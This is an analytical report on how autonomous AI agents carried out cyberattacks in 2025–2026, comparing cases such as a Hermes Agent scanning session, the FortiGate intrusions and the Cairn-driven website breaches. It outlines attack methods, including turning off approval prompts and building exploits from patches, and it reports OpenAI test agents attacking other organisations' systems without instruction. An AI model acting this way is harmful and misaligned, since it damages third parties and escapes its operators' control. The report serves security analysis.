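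Evidence from elsewhere suggests that the share of exploitable servers was low. Horizon3.ai, for example, found no exploitable n8n server among its customers. But even a small share can be enough for an attacker. If one in a thousand of the Chinese systems was exploitable, an agent that checked all of them would have found about 25 victims, while one that checked 90 would have had only a 9% chance of finding any. On that assumption, the agent failed mainly because it checked so few servers, which would support Unit 42's worry better than the argument about settings does.

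The claim is unproven, and the log isn't enough to confirm or refute it. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew, speaking of the operator's whole campaign, "Overall, they weren't very successful." Piazza said the same is true of most AI attacks the team sees.

### The case for judging by trajectory

Unit 42 says the significance lies "in the trajectory rather than the outcome" of any one campaign. There is a good argument for this view, since the agent's mistakes in May were easy to correct. A better model might read an exploit's conditions before choosing a product, and checking more servers costs only a little more money. The operator could switch to a better model without learning anything new or changing the rest of the setup.

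Attackers can also tolerate far more failures than defenders can. A failed attempt on a stranger's server costs the attacker a few cents and usually has no consequences, and one success can pay for thousands of failures. An agent that runs all night may therefore be useful to an attacker even if its success rate would be unacceptable for a human employee.

The argument's weakness is that one session can't show a trend. Unit 42 says the operator is "actively iterating" and lists refined settings, custom skills and proxy connections, but it dates none of them and has not published an earlier or later session to compare with the one from May. Nobody outside Unit 42 can tell whether this operator's agent was getting better, so the evidence for a trend has to come from research and from other attackers.

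### What agents can do with known vulnerabilities

In research, language models have improved steeply at hacking. Happe and colleagues describe how specialists began trying them on security tasks soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. GPT-3.5 was of limited use and GPT-4 showed some potential for hacking, but connecting either to other software was still laborious. That became easier in 2024, and many autonomous testing agents followed. In 2025, research prototypes using models trained to reason through problems could match junior penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. One of these prototypes became 16 to 25 times more successful with models released from around November 2025.

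Lbath and colleagues, who work at NIST and at universities in France and the United States, published the most thorough review in November 2026. They used AI agents to search more than 50,000 sources, and two of the researchers checked each of the 128 results they kept. They found that agents could discover and prove flaws in real software without human help by mid-2025. Openly available models did the same by April 2026, a month before the operator's session.

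In October 2026, researchers used DeepSeek's V4-Pro to look for flaws in a company's working code, and 94.5% of the flaws it reported were real. This figure doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed or how often it could break into a server.

How quickly a model can turn a fix into an attack should matter more to attackers who, like the operator, rely on public information. Someone who studies a patch can learn what was wrong with the old version and work out how to attack people who haven't installed the fix. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for web browsers from public patches within hours. The open model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six versions of Firefox using information that was public when each version came out. In a separate test on browser flaws, GLM 5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of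 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

None of this measures the difficulty the agent had in May. The review covers work up to proving that a flaw is real, but not break-ins or network settings. The agent already had published exploits but lacked a server with the right settings. A model that writes better exploits would still need to find such a server, although it might determine sooner that few exist, or find another way in.

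Public records don't yet show faster attacks either. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication. The median time from publication to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. They also found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. They suggest that defenders may have kept up with the larger number of flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using agents at scale or in ways that show up in the records. They say the records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

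The median excludes two flaws from the operator's attacks because CISA listed them more than 90 days after disclosure. CISA listed the Tomcat flaw after 117 days and the Windows flaw after 126.

The most autonomous attack in the review came from agents that OpenAI was testing, not from a criminal. In July 2026, the agents attacked other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face, one of the victims, confirmed the attack, as did the evaluation group METR. Lbath and colleagues classify it as A5.

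### Other attacks with AI

In the cases below, attackers gave AI very different amounts of the work. The table starts with the May session for comparison.

| Case | What people did | AI tools | Scale | Confirmed result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator's agent, May 2026 | Sent one known instruction | DeepSeek with Hermes Agent | About 174 servers | None |
| Espionage reported by Anthropic, November 2025 | 10–20% of the work | Claude Code | About 30 organisations | Several breached |
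| FortiGate firewalls, January–February 2026 | Ran the attacks with AI plans and scripts | At least two commercial services | More than 55 countries | More than 600 devices accessed |
| Web servers attacked by UAT-10147, 2026 | Ran most of the operation | Open-source AI hacking tools | List of about 170,000 web addresses | Servers in five countries, one website tied to an AI tool |
| Governments and companies in Asia, June 2026 | Worked inside at least one system | DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Code | Several countries | Breaches in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan |
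| Thailand's finance ministry, July 2026 | Directed the agent and turned off approval prompts | Hermes Agent, model not named | One ministry | Several systems compromised |
| Company websites, September–October 2026 | Wrote short instructions | Probably DeepSeek with Claude Code | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 companies breached |
| French websites, reported November 2026 | Set up the system | Several models | Media, entertainment and education sites | Victim data on a tracking server |

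### How much the people did

Anthropic reported the best-known earlier case of this kind in November 2025. It said that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it suspects of working for the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and breached several. Anthropic said that AI had automated 80% to 90% of the operation, according to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025), which draws on an Axios story.

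The percentage is a limited measure of autonomy because an attack can involve thousands of small technical steps and only a handful of important decisions. If the people decided whom to attack and what to steal, they could have done 10% of the work and still controlled the outcome. By the same measure, the operator's agent would score close to 100% for the May session, in which it achieved nothing. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do, but outsiders can't repeat its count without the same records.

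AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes attacks on FortiGate firewalls in which people had a much larger role. A Russian-speaking person or small group, probably after money, got into more than 600 of these devices between 11 January and 18 February. The attackers looked for firewalls that accepted administrators' logins from the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. They used AI services to write scripts and plan attacks, and in one case gave a service the layout of a victim's network and asked how to get further into it.

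The FortiGate attackers mostly failed at anything harder. Their own notes record patched services, closed connections, and flaws that did not apply to the version in use. AWS says that they couldn't find a new approach when the standard ones failed. The operator's agent did better, because it worked out why its first attack had failed and chose another product. Yet the FortiGate attackers got into hundreds of organisations' devices and the agent got into none. The choice of weakness mattered more than how independently the AI worked, because weak passwords are far more common than n8n servers with the right kind of open form.

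Even an attacker with limited abilities can do serious damage after getting in easily. AWS found that, after gaining access to firewalls, the attackers had copied the complete login databases of several organisations and targeted their backups, which is often a preparation for ransomware.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the network equipment company Cisco, described a case it calls "semi-autonomous". The attacker was UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking criminal group that manipulates search results for money and steals data. The group had a list of about 170,000 web addresses, split into 17 files to scan in batches. It used AI to write attack guides, fix scripts and check whether exploits worked. It also installed an AI hacking tool that scans websites and tries suitable exploits, and Talos reports one website break-in with this tool. The group broke into its other victims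 with a mix of older methods, so the length of the list is a poor measure of what the group achieved with AI.

Some attackers used AI at nearly every step but also worked inside the compromised systems by hand. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Hunt.io discovered in June. The attackers stole Thai government employees' names and national ID numbers, broke into an Afghan government site for citizens' complaints, and compromised two Taiwanese companies. DeepSeek V4-Pro planned the attacks and revised them after failures, and Claude Code carried them out. Test entries in the Thai system showed that a person had worked in it directly.

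The campaign shows that a DeepSeek model available shortly before the operator's session could contribute to real break-ins a month after that session, but not that the model could have carried them out alone.

The attackers may have used Claude Code without using Anthropic's models, because a user can connect the program to another company's model. Paganini writes that the attackers divided the work between two AI models, but in the passage he quotes, Hunt.io calls DeepSeek "the underlying reasoning model" and describes Claude Code as the part that executes. If DeepSeek was making all the decisions, the arrangement was much like the operator's, with Claude Code in place of Hermes Agent.

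### Hermes Agent in Thailand's finance ministry

The case with the most similar software is the attack on Thailand's finance ministry, which also used Hermes Agent. Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko found the attackers' files on a server in Hong Kong between 9 and 13 July (*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, 2026). The attackers had turned off Hermes Agent's approval prompts. They had got into several of the ministry's systems, but the researchers could not tell how.

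Hunt.io says that Hermes Agent largely drove the attack, but the logs the company describes cover a smaller part of it. In those logs, the agent looked for ways to gain more control over a machine, listed the programs on it and searched through files, including personnel records dating back to 2012. The attackers told it to examine at least one of the folders. The agent was therefore exploring systems that someone had already entered, and the logs do not show it breaking in. Hunt.io found no evidence that the attackers took the files, and the ministry has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to The Record.

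The Thai logs and the operator's log cover different parts of an attack. In May, Hermes Agent searched for a way in and didn't find one. In July, it worked inside a network that was already open to it. Neither log shows it breaking in, so together they don't show that the program can carry out a whole attack. Happe and colleagues overstate the evidence when they cite the Thai case as an autonomous hack of the ministry.

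### Whether AI has increased the number of attacks

According to NDTV, TeamT5 found that groups linked to the Chinese government had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to write advanced malware.

That is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed in the same period. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, which gave attackers many more flaws to choose from whether or not they used AI. TeamT5 also says it could not always identify the model involved. Its finding is consistent with AI helping experienced hackers do more, but it doesn't show that agents are attacking on their own or how many of the extra attacks succeeded.

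All these comparisons are also limited by how the evidence was found. Amazon, Talos and Hunt.io saw inside the operations because the attackers had left files open on the internet, as the operator's agent did. Attackers who make that mistake are probably less careful than average, and may be less skilled. More capable attackers could be getting better results from AI without appearing in any of these reports.

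### The attacks reported in autumn 2026

The strongest support for Unit 42's argument about trajectory came in October. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents break into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere (Reuters, in NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*). The hacker ran the agents with Cairn, an open-source program, and gave instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

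From 25 September, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites, so they broke into about 8% of them. At that rate, the operator's agent would have broken into about 14 of its 174 servers. But the operator's agent took one published exploit at a time and looked for a server it would fit, while the agents in October started with a website and looked for anything wrong with it. A successful break-in typically took them around 23 hours. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for its other systems, found a control panel and, after hours of trial and error, got it to run their commands.

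Fagerland estimated the cost at about $5,000, or roughly $50 for each successful break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that this is not a confirmed bill. It also reports that Fagerland thought the hacker was probably using Claude Code with a DeepSeek model but found it hard to be sure. If so, the combination resembles the one in the June campaign. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and another victim, SharkNinja, said the hacked site held only product support material.

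In November, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had attacked French websites with a system that needed no human help. Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* explains that the system compares a program's code before and after each patch to find the flaw the patch fixes, then writes and launches an exploit. The researchers inferred that the hackers spoke Russian from comments in the code, and identified the French targets from victim data on a tracking server, according to the Bulgarian news report *Безпрецедентно*.

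Free Press Journal describes this as the first fully autonomous AI attack, while UA.News' *Google reports likely first fully automated AI cyberattack* says it is "likely" the first. Anthropic made a similar claim for its 2025 case, though it allowed for some human involvement. Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer, a July 2026 operation, as the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by a language model. Which case came first depends on whether choosing the victims counts as part of the attack and whether the attack has to succeed. If success doesn't matter, the operator's agent has a fair claim.

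As recently as September, Google had not yet seen agents exploit zero-days in live systems entirely on their own, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. The French case does not quite contradict that, because the system worked from patches, so the software makers already knew about the flaws. Unlike the operator's agent, which relied on other people's exploits, the system Google found could write its own.
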